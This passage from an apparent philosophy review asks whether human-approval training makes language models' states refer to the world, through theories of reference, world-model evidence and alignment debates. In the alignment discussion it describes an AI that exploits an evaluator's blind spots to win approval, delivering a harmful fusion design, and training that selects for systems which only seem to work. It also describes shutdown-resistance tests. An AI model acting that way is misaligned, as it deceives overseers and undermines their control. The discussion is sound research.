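A reward model scores most of the outputs in RLHF, so one might expect training to select states that are about those scores, not about anyone's beliefs.

The critics' argument against truth is also a problem for their own view that approval selects for what evaluators believe. They argue that once the evaluator's rating is known, the facts make no further difference to training. But once the reward model's score is known, the evaluator's belief makes no further difference either. Similarly, once we know how much energy the frog absorbed, it doesn't matter whether a fly supplied it. If that showed that the frog's detector isn't about flies, it would also show that approval-trained states aren't about human beliefs. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* therefore needs a reason to choose beliefs over scores. A critic could say that beliefs explain the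 scores, because developers fitted the reward model to people's choices. But facts explain many of those beliefs in the same way, so this reason supports the truth reading as well.

The reward model also changes which errors reach the main model. Suppose evaluators compare "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and 85% of their choices favour "Canberra". On the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted difference in score is

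$$r_{\text{Canberra}} - r_{\text{Sydney}} = \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73$$

"Canberra" then scores higher every time the question comes up, even though 15% of the choices went the other way, so the reward model identifies the capital more reliably than a randomly chosen evaluator. If 70% of the choices favour "Sydney" instead, that false answer scores about 0.85 higher every time, and the choices of the 30% who knew better only reduce the difference. This is a further problem for the idea that the cases in which evaluators knew the answer can fix the function, because reinforcement learning may never reward the answer those evaluators preferred.

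### What the instructions ask for

Developers ask evaluators to reward honest or truthful answers, rather than answers that match the evaluators' own beliefs. An evaluator who learns that she approved a falsehood will normally say she made a mistake, because she was trying to reward true answers.

For Millikan, Neander and Shea, however, an intention matters only through what it causes. An evaluator who follows the instruction as well as she can will reward what she believes to be true, and the training record contains her choice but not her willingness to change it if she learned she was wrong. The instruction does have an effect if it makes her look things up before rating, or if it leads developers to correct the record. Otherwise it is evidence only of what she hoped to select for, which may differ from what she selected for.

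*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) would give intentions a more direct role. It proposes that an AI system has the function of doing what people design, deploy or use it to do, regardless of what its training rewarded. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions would have that function even if it was trained only to predict text. A component of the chatbot would get its function from how it helps answer those questions, even if the engineers don't know how it works. The paper compares this to Roman concrete, which lasts in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but the paper holds that forming them was still the minerals' function because the builders wanted concrete that would last.

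On this account, "Kraków" is a success whatever the evaluator thought of it. The paper gives a practical reason for preferring this account. Researchers who look inside models usually want to know how a component helps or hinders the work people now use the model for, and its training history may be a poor guide to that.

But this doesn't show that approval supplies the connection, since the standard now comes from the people who deploy the chatbot. If a second company deployed the same model to flatter its customers, some of the same states could acquire different functions and perhaps different contents. The account also doesn't guarantee that any component is about the facts. The minerals' function was to form plates, because that was how they helped. If a chatbot usually answers correctly because one of its states tracks what educated people believe, then by the same rule that state's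 function is to track those beliefs.

### Borrowing the evaluator's connection

Cojocariu, writing as a master's student at the University of Bucharest, objects more broadly that the model only borrows its connection to the world from its evaluators. He accepts that training is a real form of selection and that evaluators bring standards such as factual accuracy to it. But a frog whose states acquire content goes hungry itself when those states are wrong, whereas training selects a language model by a standard that comes from the evaluators' experience. In his view, an evaluator's rating applies a standard based on the world to the text without putting the model in contact with the world.

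He illustrates the difference with settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum and "heavy" describes a different feeling. The model keeps telling people to step outside for fresh air until someone retrains it on the settlers' writing. Cojocariu notes that a frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, whereas the model's states change only when the text does.

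The example shows that the model is badly out of date, which can also happen to a person. Someone who wakes from a long coma and names the wrong president has said something false about the country, and her words still refer to it. The Martian advice is dangerous because it is false about Mars, which is hard to explain if the model's words aren't connected to anything beyond text.

Getting the standard of success from an evaluator isn't enough to break the connection either. Breeders decided which pointing dogs had puppies, and they approved of the ones that were good at finding birds. It would be odd to conclude that the dog's states are about the breeder's opinions. But the dog smells the bird for itself, so the comparison doesn't answer the part of Cojocariu's complaint about contact. The fruit robot also has contact, since it handles fruit, and only its standard of success comes from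 the evaluator. A chatbot gets its standard from evaluators too, but it lacks contact with the things its concepts are supposed to stand for.

Human learners sometimes lack direct feedback from the thing itself too. Cojocariu says that a child learns "hot" from the burn, not from anyone's approval. But a student learns "uranium" from lessons and exams, and her marks depend on what her teacher believes. If selection by approval always made a learner's states represent the approver's beliefs, the student's concept would stand for her teacher's beliefs about uranium, not for the metal. Cojocariu can answer that the student, unlike a chatbot, has at least handled other metals. A defender of *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* would then have to say that something other than her marks connects her word to uranium.

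## The view that the link does not depend on approval

Many philosophers of language would say that the student's word refers to uranium because of the word's history, no matter what earned her good marks. If the same is true of language models, their words already referred to things before people rated their answers. Other researchers think the link lies in a model's internal structure, which also forms largely before approval training. Sceptics reply that words refer only if their user has intentions, and that models have none and can't get them from ratings.

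### Words that refer through their history

An older theory holds that a name refers to whatever fits the information a speaker associates with it. Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that Luke, the student who texted that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, learned everything he knows about Peano from a one-sentence article making the same mistake. His information fits Gödel, so the theory implies that his "Peano" refers to Gödel and that his message is true. But the message is false, so something else must connect his word to Peano.

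Saul Kripke proposed that people give a person or thing a name, and others learn it and pass it on. Luke's word traces back to Peano through the writer of the article and everyone the writer learned it from. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about "water" by imagining a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because that is the liquid each community has used it for. This view is called externalism because it holds that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

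Mandelkern and Linzen apply this view to language models. On this view, the strings in the training text already have histories that lead back to people and things, so they are more than the bare symbols that sceptics say a model receives. A model that learned from Luke's article could therefore make Luke's mistake about Peano, provided that it belongs to the community of speakers in the relevant sense. Whether a model can meet this condition is their central question, and they don't claim to settle it. To support the idea that it can, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a screen of text. If he learned to write fluently, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. But Izzy is a person, and readers may credit him with intentions that they wouldn't credit to a model.

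Kripke thought that a learner has to intend to use a name as the person she heard it from did, so someone who calls his pet aardvark "Napoleon" isn't talking about the emperor. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no intentions and argues that they don't need them to refer. Kripke's requirement is meant to keep later uses of a name continuous with earlier ones. Learning to predict text does this for a model, because it makes the model use words as the people who wrote the text used them. After that, a word keeps its reference unless something makes the speaker use it differently. Koch extends the argument to words such as "water" and "money", which people can introduce by pointing to examples.

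On this account, the initial training on text is enough to sustain reference without human feedback. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that relying on training history alone makes reference too easy, since a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops could have the same history as a competent one. Koch can partly answer that such a model wouldn't use names as its training texts do, but he then needs to say how closely a model must match human use.

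### New sentences and new names

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether a language model's words could get their meaning second-hand, as the words on a photocopy do. If the wind blows a page of a Shakespeare biography into a broken photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody meant to copy it. Models are harder to explain this way because they write sentences nobody has written before. A program that picks words at random from a library might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by luck, and they judge that this sentence would mean nothing, even if each word still referred. A modern model's output, by contrast, depends on whether its training text made sense. If developers had trained it on gibberish, it would write gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this dependence lets a new sentence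 inherit meaning from old ones.

The idea that names inherit their reference from earlier use doesn't explain new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody in the training text had used it for him, so ChatGPT could not have inherited its reference from there.

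They reject the idea that human feedback could supply the missing link, because models trained without it also produce apparently meaningful text. They conjecture that these models could also do the naming task well enough. The example doesn't show this, because ChatGPT had already been trained on human approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière can also repeat their reply that impressive output doesn't establish meaning.

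Lederman and Mahowald find it simpler to suppose that the model intended the name "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. They draw on interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing so explains its behaviour well. The theory doesn't require the system to be conscious. They offer the new names as some evidence of such intentions, but acknowledge that one could instead deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

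Most of this debate concerns the words a model produces. A photocopied "mango" refers to mangoes, although nothing inside the photocopier stands for a mango. Externalism could therefore be right about a chatbot's words even if none of its internal states are about the world.

### Internal structure that matches the world

A second approach starts from the states themselves. A structural correspondence is a way of pairing internal states with things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. If *f* pairs each state with a thing, *R* is a relation between states and *S* is a relation between things, then for any states *a* and *b*,

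$$a \mathrel{R} b \iff f(a) \mathrel{S} f(b)$$

Rats have such a correspondence in their brains. Certain cells each respond to a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* reviews similar findings in language models. Abdou and colleagues found that the similarities between a model's internal states for colour words correspond modestly but reliably to the similarities between the colours themselves. Gurnee and Tegmark estimated the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a model's internal activity.

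But a matching structure is easy to find. Suppose the fruit robot has three states with activity levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which it forms for mangoes containing 9%, 12% and 15% sugar. The order of the states by activity then matches the order of the mangoes by sweetness. It also matches the order of any three buildings of different heights, or the order by age of any three people born in different years. If matching were enough for representation, the robot's states would represent those heights and ages too.

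Søgaard replies that the matches in language models are harder to get by chance because they cover many concepts, use a fixed measure of distance between states, and involve relations that people recognise. Researchers have built bilingual dictionaries by lining up the word vectors of two languages without starting from any translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to one another.

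That makes coincidence unlikely, but the match could still be a by-product of a match with something else. People may write about turquoise and blue in similar contexts because the colours look alike, so a model that mirrored only those contexts would mirror the colours too. Similarly, the dictionaries connect an English word to a German one but don't show how either connects to fruit. Søgaard allows for this by claiming only "weak" reference, a relation to other representations of the world, such as images, rather than to the world in itself.

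Many philosophers therefore also require that the system use the correspondence, and that its success at some task depend on how good the correspondence is. A rat's map of places meets this requirement if the rat uses it to plan routes and gets lost when the map is wrong.

The best-known evidence that a model trained on sequences can use such a map comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could read from its internal activity which squares were empty, black or white. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal in the new position, even if that position could never arise in a legal game. The model was therefore using its internal representation of the board to choose moves,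 although no human evaluator had rated its moves.

Later work by Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the model's states were easier to read in terms of "mine" and "theirs" than "black" and "white". The model had divided the board into categories that suited its task, which differed from the ones the researchers had first looked for.

Othello is an unusually favourable case because a list of moves completely determines the position on the board, whereas no amount of text determines how much sugar is in the mangoes in crate four. An illegal move is also nearly always a bad prediction in a list of legal ones, but text prediction doesn't penalise falsehood. The experiment shows that predicting sequences can produce an internal model of the situation underlying them, but not how far a model of ordinary text represents mangoes and how far it represents what people write about them.

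### The argument from missing intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have a literal meaning and that language models don't have the right intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat caught in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Her listeners can all see what it is and naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, but most people would judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though the context suggested a cricket bat.

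They extend the argument beyond ambiguous words. Any string of sounds or letters could have meant almost anything, and conventions differ between communities. In Canada "boot" means footwear, while in Britain it can also mean the trunk of a car. Determining which convention a speaker is following requires her intention. If a model has no such intention, nothing makes "boot" in its sentence mean footwear rather than the trunk of a car.

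Mandelkern and Linzen think that ambiguity can be resolved without intentions. If a model writes that Kim won't eat the kiwi, the surrounding words may show whether "kiwi" refers to the fruit or the bird. The model's internal states may show this too, because models often form different vectors for different senses of a word. Surrounding words explain Sita's case poorly, because her context favoured the wrong meaning. Internal states explain it better, since something inside her also settled what she meant. The dispute is then over whether a vector that separates fruit from birds is enough like an intention to settle what the word means.

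Hattangadi and Schoubye give two reasons for thinking that models lack the relevant intentions. One is that models trained purely on text have no information about the things words refer to. This is hard to reconcile with the dates and locations that Gurnee and Tegmark recovered, and it doesn't cover models that also learn from images. The other is that the way models learn and process information doesn't give them the necessary attitudes. An interpretationist would disagree, because on that theory whether a model has intentions depends on how well they explain its behaviour, not on its internal workings. Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that readers can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs.

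Baggio and Murphy are also sceptical, but for a different reason. In their 2024 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, they argued that shared history can't explain reference in general. One of their objections, as Søgaard reports, is that a model may split "Peano" into fragments, and a fragment needn't be the kind of expression that has a history leading back to anyone. Externalists can answer that the fragments together still spell a name with such a history. Baggio and Murphy seem to accept the historical account for some kinds of word, but they conclude that models grasp relations between words without referring to anything.

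### Six positions and two identical models

Søgaard sorts the debate into five existing positions and adds his own.

| Position | Do models grasp relations between words? | Do their words refer? | What supplies reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | Nothing |
| Relations between words only | Yes | No | Nothing |
| World models | Yes | Yes | Internal structure that matches the world |
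| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes | The history of the words |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only in chatbots | Learning from human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes | Internal structure and history |

He places Mandelkern and Linzen, along with Koch, under communicative chains, and Baggio and Murphy under relations between words only. Hattangadi and Schoubye are closest to the first row, although their argument is about intentions rather than syntax. He thinks different words depend on different links, and that a model's internal structure is the more natural source for colour words and history for proper names.

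Søgaard attributes the "chatbots only" position, on which a model refers only after training on human feedback, to Butlin and to the 2023 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper. He objects by imagining a model that already answers so well that a round of feedback changes none of its parameters. The model is identical before and after feedback, yet it is supposed to refer only afterwards. He finds it absurd that, if people copied both versions and shared them online, some copies would refer and others wouldn't, even though nobody could tell them apart by examining them.

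Externalists cannot easily use this objection, because they already accept that identical things can differ in reference, as the ants' pattern and Luke's message do. Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept such a difference between a trained model and its random duplicate. The objection is stronger for someone who thinks reference should explain what a system can do, because the two identical models can do the same things.

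### What approval could still change

If a word refers through its history, approval training comes too late to create the link between the word and its referent, but it might change what the word refers to. Koch grants that people could train an AI system to deviate from human usage. Suppose evaluators reward a chatbot for calling every red mango "ripe", including the sour ones. On Kripke's account, the word would probably still mean ripe, because the evaluators are mistaken about mangoes, not introducing a new use of the word, and the chatbot would say more false things. But if a company deliberately adopted "ripe" as its code word for red fruit and trained the chatbot to use it that way, the word could come to refer to red fruit.

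Gareth Evans thought reference could also change without anyone intending it. On his theory, a name refers to the main causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Koch suggests that a model's nearest equivalent to this information is what it has learned about the words that surround the name. If this also applies to "ripe", enough mistaken ratings could make red fruit the main source. But a model learns most of what it knows about the word from a much larger body of training text, so a short round of ratings seems unlikely to do this.

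If the link depends on internal structure, approval can affect it more directly. Evaluators who taste the mangoes would reward a robot for relying on an accurate internal ordering of sweetness, and training could make that ordering more precise. Evaluators who only look at the mangoes would reward it for relying on colour. The ordering of sweetness might then remain but no longer affect the gripper, or training might distort it until it no longer matched the fruit. Even an intact ordering could stop representing sweetness once the robot no longer used it, according to the theories that require a system to use a correspondence. Researchers could test for distortion by comparing the model's internal structure before and after approval training.

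Hattangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's outputs have no meaning, so approval has no meaning to strengthen or redirect. An evaluator who approves a sentence about a bat has decided for herself which kind of bat it is about, and her rating doesn't give the model an intention. Training may still make the sentences more useful to people who interpret them in the ordinary way. An interpretationist could give approval a larger role. If training made a model's answers more consistent, beliefs and intentions would explain its behaviour better, which would strengthen the case that it has them. This would hold even if evaluators had trained the model to be consistently wrong about mangoes.

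## The argument that winning approval requires learning what human words pick out

The owner of a fruit company may want to know whether her robot will keep putting ripe mangoes in the ripe bin after training ends, even if she has no interest in theories of reference. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, approach the subject from this practical side. Their best case for approval training assumes little about meaning. They treat the evaluator as something the robot has to predict, and ask what it must learn to predict her well.

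### From approval to ripeness

The reasoning goes like this:

1. An evaluator approves a result when it satisfies the word she has in mind, such as "ripe" or "safe".
2. The results vary widely. Over a season, the robot handles mangoes of many sizes, colours and varieties, some of them bruised, chilled or picked early.
3. To keep winning approval, the robot has to predict which fruit she will call ripe, including kinds of fruit it has never handled.
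4. Redness, softness and smell each go with her verdicts on some fruit but not on others. Sugar goes with them throughout, because sugar is what makes a mango ripe.
5. The cheapest way to predict her verdicts is therefore to estimate sugar, and training that favours cheap predictors will produce a state that tracks it.

A predictor is simple, in this sense, if it covers many cases with few separate rules. A robot that sorted fruit by colour would need one exception for varieties that stay green, another for dyed fruit and another for fruit under yellow light. The robot can't see sugar, so it has to estimate it from several clues, but then one rule covers all these cases.

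Training does sometimes find a compact rule when many others would fit. Researchers trained a small network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. After training on 80% of the 3,481 possible problems, the network also solved the rest, although many other rules fit the training problems equally well. But this is an easy case, because the training answers contained no human errors.

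An evaluator makes mistakes, so her verdicts will consistently match the presence of sugar only if she can detect it. The speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches when she says "beech", but a robot trained on her approval would learn to bring her either tree. Approval training passes on her ability to sort things, which may be much less precise than the reference of her words.

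### Rating fruit and rating sentences

This argument works better when the evaluator rates fruit than when she rates sentences about fruit. She can taste real fruit, and its variety comes from outside the training process. Weather, growers and delivery lorries produce unplanned combinations of sugar and colour, and a robot that sorts by colour will lose her approval on some of them.

An evaluator who can't see the crate may rate a chatbot's sentence about it by whether the sentence is clear, plausible and confident, and those features may predict her ratings on every other topic too. She could rate ten thousand varied sentences about mangoes without comparing any of them with a mango. A person who asks a chatbot for a bread recipe, bakes the loaf and then rates the recipe is much more like the fruit robot's evaluator, even though the chatbot produced only text.

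Rating results helps less with some words than with others. An evaluator can taste a mango on the day the robot sorts it, but whether something is safe depends largely on what would happen in conditions that may not arise for years. A bridge that inspectors approve on its opening day might have a fault that appears only in a flood, so even an evaluator who examines the real bridge could reward a system for something that merely resembles safety.

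### How many ratings separate sugar from colour

Suppose the robot could sort by sugar or by colour. Most mangoes give no reason to prefer one rule, because both rules put them in the same bin. Only a sweet green mango or a sour red one can separate them. If sugar and colour disagree on a fraction *d* of the fruit and the evaluator rates *n* mangoes, then

$$\text{expected telling cases} = nd, \qquad P(\text{no telling cases}) = (1-d)^n$$

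If sugar and colour disagree on 5% of the fruit, 200 ratings should include about 10 mangoes on which they disagree, and the chance of including none is roughly 1 in 28,500. If they disagree on only 0.1% of the fruit, the chance of including none is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so the robot would probably finish training without any rating that favoured sugar over colour. The evaluator would need to rate about 3,000 mangoes to have a 95% chance of including at least one on which they disagree.

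Rare disagreement can still matter, because its rate depends on which fruit the robot sorts. A colour-sorting robot would go wrong on only one mango in a thousand while the fruit comes from the same orchards. If the company starts buying a variety that stays green, the robot could reject every ripe mango in the delivery.

The owner could add green-ripening mangoes to the training set, which takes much less work than collecting thousands more ratings. But to do this, she has to suspect that the robot is using colour. It could be relying on something she has never considered, such as the smell of one supplier's crates.

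Telling cases also help only if she judges the fruit in the right way. Suppose she rates 10 of them, and a momentary slip spoils one rating in ten. If she tastes the fruit, nine of her ratings will typically agree with sugar and one with colour. The ratings are then far more probable if sugar is the right rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{ratings}\mid \text{sugar})}{P(\text{ratings}\mid \text{colour})}=\frac{0.9^9\times 0.1}{0.1^9\times 0.9}=9^8\approx 43\text{ million}$$

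If she only looks, nine ratings agree with colour instead, and the evidence favours colour by the same 43 million to one. If she tastes half of them, glances at the rest and makes no slips, the ratings favour neither rule. A robot that predicted her ratings, given how she had examined each mango, would match them in all three cases.

### Concepts that exist before the first rating

The robot has so far had to learn everything from ratings, but in practice approval training starts with a model that already has many internal states, so the ratings may only need to select one of them. A yes-or-no rating can at best eliminate half the remaining candidates, so ten ideal ratings could pick out one concept from 1,024, and twenty could pick one from more than a million. Real ratings usually eliminate fewer, because most mangoes don't distinguish between most of the candidates.

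The alignment researcher John Wentworth explored this possibility in *Alignment By Default* (2020), using human values as the concept he wanted a model to have. He began with a system that would predict perfectly but lack usable concepts. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest contains everything about its trees, but finding a tree in it would take a complicated rule for grouping molecules. He called such a rule an embedding. Real neural networks often have much simpler embeddings. In some, a single neuron or a direction in the activity of a few neurons responds to trees, although nobody gave the network labelled examples.

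Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction. The exact positions of a tree's molecules make no detectable difference to anything far away, because noise in between hides their effects. A short summary of the tree keeps the information that matters at a distance. Any system that must make predictions without tracking every molecule therefore has a reason to use that summary.

The summary depends on how the world is arranged, so different learners should arrive at much the same one. Alignment researchers call this the natural abstraction hypothesis. One reviewer of the post observed that human brains and image-recognition networks both seem to have a concept of trees, but neither has a concept covering only heads and thumbs. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth suggests that even an alien with a radically different view of the world could notice that examining one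 tree provides information about others.

If the hypothesis is right, it reduces Coelho Mollo and Millière's worry that a model's contents might be alien. Sugar looks like a good candidate for a shared concept. It affects how a mango tastes, how it ferments and how many wasps it attracts, so a system that predicted any of these things would benefit from tracking sugar. The cut-off for "ripe", however, is a sugar level the greengrocer chose. Nothing else in nature need change at that level, so a model has to learn the cut-off from the ratings.

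Wentworth judged that there was about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. He thought values were less straightforward than trees because they are properties of people rather than separate objects, much as a branching pattern is a property of a tree. He later explained that the claim concerned the things people care about rather than values themselves, and raised his estimate to at least 85%.

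The Othello experiments only partially support the hypothesis, because the model represented the real board but sorted the pieces into its own categories. How closely these match human categories is hard to judge without a measure of closeness between concepts. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* proposes a mathematical account of what words point to inside a world-model, partly so that researchers could calculate limits on how well a network's concepts match human ones. It compares current attempts to find such concepts in networks to throwing darts in the dark.

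### Why more ratings can make things worse

Even a model that has the right concept could learn to use a different one. Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, considered an AI that explores the world without labels and then receives a few human-chosen examples of what people want. He found the design appealing but expected it to fail because the examples would fit many concepts besides the intended one. An image classifier can make a similar mistake by treating the grass in the background as part of what makes something a dog. The examples would also fit the concept "things that people choose as examples", which correctly explains why they are there. Steiner compared this to looking at a pointing finger instead of the thing it points to.

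In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth accepts that data on what people want is always a proxy for what they actually want. He hopes the data might be too noisy for the system to learn the difference. The system would already have a simple concept of what people actually want, which would predict the ratings well, and it would never learn enough about how people produced the ratings to predict them better. The data would have to be good enough to select the right concept but too noisy to reveal the rating process, and he warns that such data may not exist.

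In the fruit example, a robot could see enough ratings to learn to prefer sugar to colour without encountering the evaluator's mistakes, if those mistakes are rare. Suppose she tastes every mango, and sugar and colour disagree on 5% of them. One variety, 0.1% of the fruit, is so acidic that it tastes sour to her despite its sugar, and she wrongly calls it unripe. In 200 ratings, the robot would see about 10 cases that favour sugar over colour, and would have an 82% chance of never encountering her mistake. In 33,000 ratings, as many as InstructGPT's reward model had prompts, it would encounter the mistake about 33 times. A capable robot could then learn to predict what she calls ripe, including her errors. If she instead made predictable mistakes on 5% of the fruit, they would appear as quickly as the cases where colour fails, and no number of ratings would reliably include one without the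 other.

This is a problem for the practical argument, which relies on wide experience to rule out substitutes. More ratings and a more capable model rule out colour as a substitute for ripeness, but they also help the model distinguish ripeness from the evaluator's opinion of it, and approval then favours her opinion.

An existing concept of sugar might help, because the robot could use it instead of building one. But the robot probably has a concept of redness too. A model trained on human text may also already have a concept of what people approve of, since approval explains much of what they write. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes it more likely that the right concept is available, but it doesn't imply that this concept is easier to use than the alternatives.

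Wentworth put the chance that training would select the right concept at 10–20%, assuming that the model had a simple embedding of human values. Multiplying this by his original 70% gives 7–14%. His overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He expected most training objectives to be so poor that even a little data would distinguish them from what people want. Developers might improve their chances by trying various objectives and keeping the systems that seem to work, but this would select for systems that look as if they work, which he considered the main way the approach would fail.

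### Whether an English sentence can locate a concept

A person who wants ripe mangoes might not need to rate thousands of them if she can ask for ripe ones. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested something similar in the comments on *The Pointers Problem*. The problem is how to match the variables in a person's model of the world to variables in an AI's model and to things in the world, when some may have no match in either. Ngo thought a sufficiently advanced AI would probably understand very well what he meant by English words. It might even understand what a more intelligent version of him, with more coherent concepts, would want them to refer to. He concluded that people could find the corresponding variables in the AI's model by describing their concepts in English.

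Adam Shimi, another researcher in the discussion, replied that Ngo had stated this rather than argued for it. Shimi imagined asking an AI for a fusion power generator. The AI's concept might describe the most efficient way to achieve fusion and leave out most details of construction, while the person's concept includes safety guidelines. The concept most useful to an AI need not be the one people use, even if both have the same name. Shimi compared this to physics, where successive theories have used words such as "gravity" and "electricity" differently.

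The physics comparison supports him less than the generator example does. According to the externalists discussed earlier, people can change their theory of water completely and still refer to the same liquid. Newton and Einstein might likewise have given different accounts of one thing. In the generator example, however, the two concepts would apply to different machines, and the person who asked for a generator would notice the difference, though perhaps too late.

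A third participant pointed out that "the AI understands what I mean" could describe two abilities. The AI might be able to match the things in a person's model of the world with things in its own, so that both pick out essentially the same parts of the world. Or it might be very good at predicting whatever she does that depends on a word, such as pressing a button or saying she is satisfied. A robot that knows exactly which mangoes the evaluator will call ripe has the second ability. If she wrongly rejects a sweet but acidic variety, the robot predicts the rejection even though those mangoes are ripe.

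Approval training directly rewards a model for predicting what a human rater will approve. The practical argument is that the model will also come to use a word such as "ripe" for the same things she does. How often this happens depends on how often she misapplies the word. Ngo's proposal faces the same difficulty, because a model could talk fluently about ripeness either by predicting her approval or by knowing what "ripe" refers to. Asking the model to define the word helps little, since people also approve of good definitions.

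### Understanding a word and acting on it

Wentworth replied to Ngo that a matching variable inside the AI isn't enough. People also have to know which variable it is, or have some other way to direct training at it. Suppose developers train an AI to maximise how often a person presses a button, and she promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. Even if the AI knows exactly what she wants, it can still give her a design with harmful side effects that she is unlikely to notice until after she has pressed the button.

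Ngo proposed treating this as a separate "motivation problem", the problem of making an AI care about a concept it already has. He illustrated it with an alien who talks with a person about happiness until they agree on what the word means and what it refers to. The alien might still not care whether people are happy. More conversation wouldn't necessarily help, because the alien has no misunderstanding left to correct.

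He also argued that the effort needed to get an AI to act on a concept depends on its motivations. For example, a precise English phrase would be enough for an alien that obeys every command it understands. A second alien might need a few labelled examples and rewards, a third might need neurosurgery, and a fourth might change only after millennia of selective breeding. It seemed to Ngo that if solving the pointers problem includes getting the AI to do what people mean, it includes most of alignment.

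Wentworth answered that all four cases have the same difficulty. The phrase has to specify everything the obedient alien wouldn't guess, the examples have to reward the right thing in every relevant respect, and the surgeon has to find the right neurons. Another commenter asked whether the human reward system meets that standard when it gives people their values. Wentworth replied that designers would still need to know which values they wanted the AI to end up with.

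Ngo's distinction is useful for understanding approval training even if Wentworth is right about the shared difficulty. Developers use the same ratings to select a concept and to make the model act on it, and the ratings could succeed at one and fail at the other. A robot with a language model might correctly explain what "ripe" means but still fill the bin with sour fruit if its sugar-tracking state doesn't affect its gripper.

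### Text about an act

People can miss this difference when they mistake a model's words about an action for the action itself. Wentworth criticised this mistake in *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments* (2023). His example was a conversation in which someone typed that they needed to shut a chatbot down to adjust its goals, and the chatbot agreed. Some readers saw this as evidence that the chatbot would let people correct it. But nobody had tried to shut it down, by pressing a reset button or stopping the program on the server, so the conversation didn't test how the system would respond if they did.

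Wentworth acknowledged that words can be connected to actions. AutoGPT, an early language-model agent, writes plans in English and carries them out by running code. He described a better test for such systems. An experimenter would pause the system mid-task and insert a report that the user was trying to shut it down, placing it where the system normally receives observations. She would then check whether its plan allowed the shutdown and whether it carried out that plan. Wentworth expected a system told to be obedient to pass. He thought the result would be real evidence about that system, though not about others built on language models, and that the test would miss the most worrying failures, which don't show in outward behaviour.

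If an evaluator approves the sentence "I would never put a sour mango in the ripe bin", training makes similar sentences more probable. This training affects the sorting only if the states that produce the sentence also influence the gripper, or if training changes both together. Evaluators can test the sorting directly by rating the fruit in the bin.

Ignoring what models say about themselves would be a mistake, however. A reviewer of *Symbol/Referent Confusions* noted that when a child says she is a fairy, an accurate diarist would write only that she claims to be one. But when a man introduces himself as a chemist, most people would write that he is a chemist, because such claims are usually true. The reviewer also showed two of Anthropic's models a redacted summary of an experiment and asked them to predict how the unnamed model had behaved. Claude 3 Opus correctly predicted more harmful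 responses, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly predicted that the model would stay safe. One trial with each model is little evidence of how reliable such predictions are, but it shows that two models from the same company can give opposite answers about the same behaviour.

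## When the evaluator's own concept points at nothing, or at the wrong thing

Even if approval training gives the robot exactly the evaluator's concept, that concept may not refer to anything real. For ripeness, a perfect copy would be a complete success, because mangoes really contain sugar. But if eighteenth-century chemists had trained a machine by approving its explanations of fire, a perfect copy of their concepts would have included that of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist.

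Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* is the usual statement of this difficulty. He argues that what people value depends on quantities in their own picture of the world, and that some of those quantities may not correspond to anything outside that picture.

### What people value and what their choices reveal

Wentworth represents a person as an idealised decision-maker with a world-model, a network of variables connected by cause and effect. She observes a few of them directly, such as patches of colour, and infers the rest. The inferred ones are latent variables, and they include nearly everything she cares about, such as trees, other people and whether a smiling face hides misery. If *X* stands for all the variables in her model *M*, and *u*(*X*) for how much she values a given state of them, she chooses the action

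$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_M\left[u(X) \mid do(a)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_M$ means the average over everything her model treats as possible, and *do*(*a*) means that she brings the action about herself.

The evaluator's values depend on the true state of the variables. In Wentworth's example, a friend of someone who went missing ten years ago can want him to be living happily, and not merely want to think so, yet never find out whether he is. But the evaluator's choices depend only on the average value she calculates from her own beliefs, so anyone who watches her choose or collects her ratings sees the effects of her estimates.

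Some of what she values leaves no trace in her choices at all. Let *Y* be the happiness of strangers whom nothing she does will affect, and let *g*(*Y*) be the value she places on it. Then

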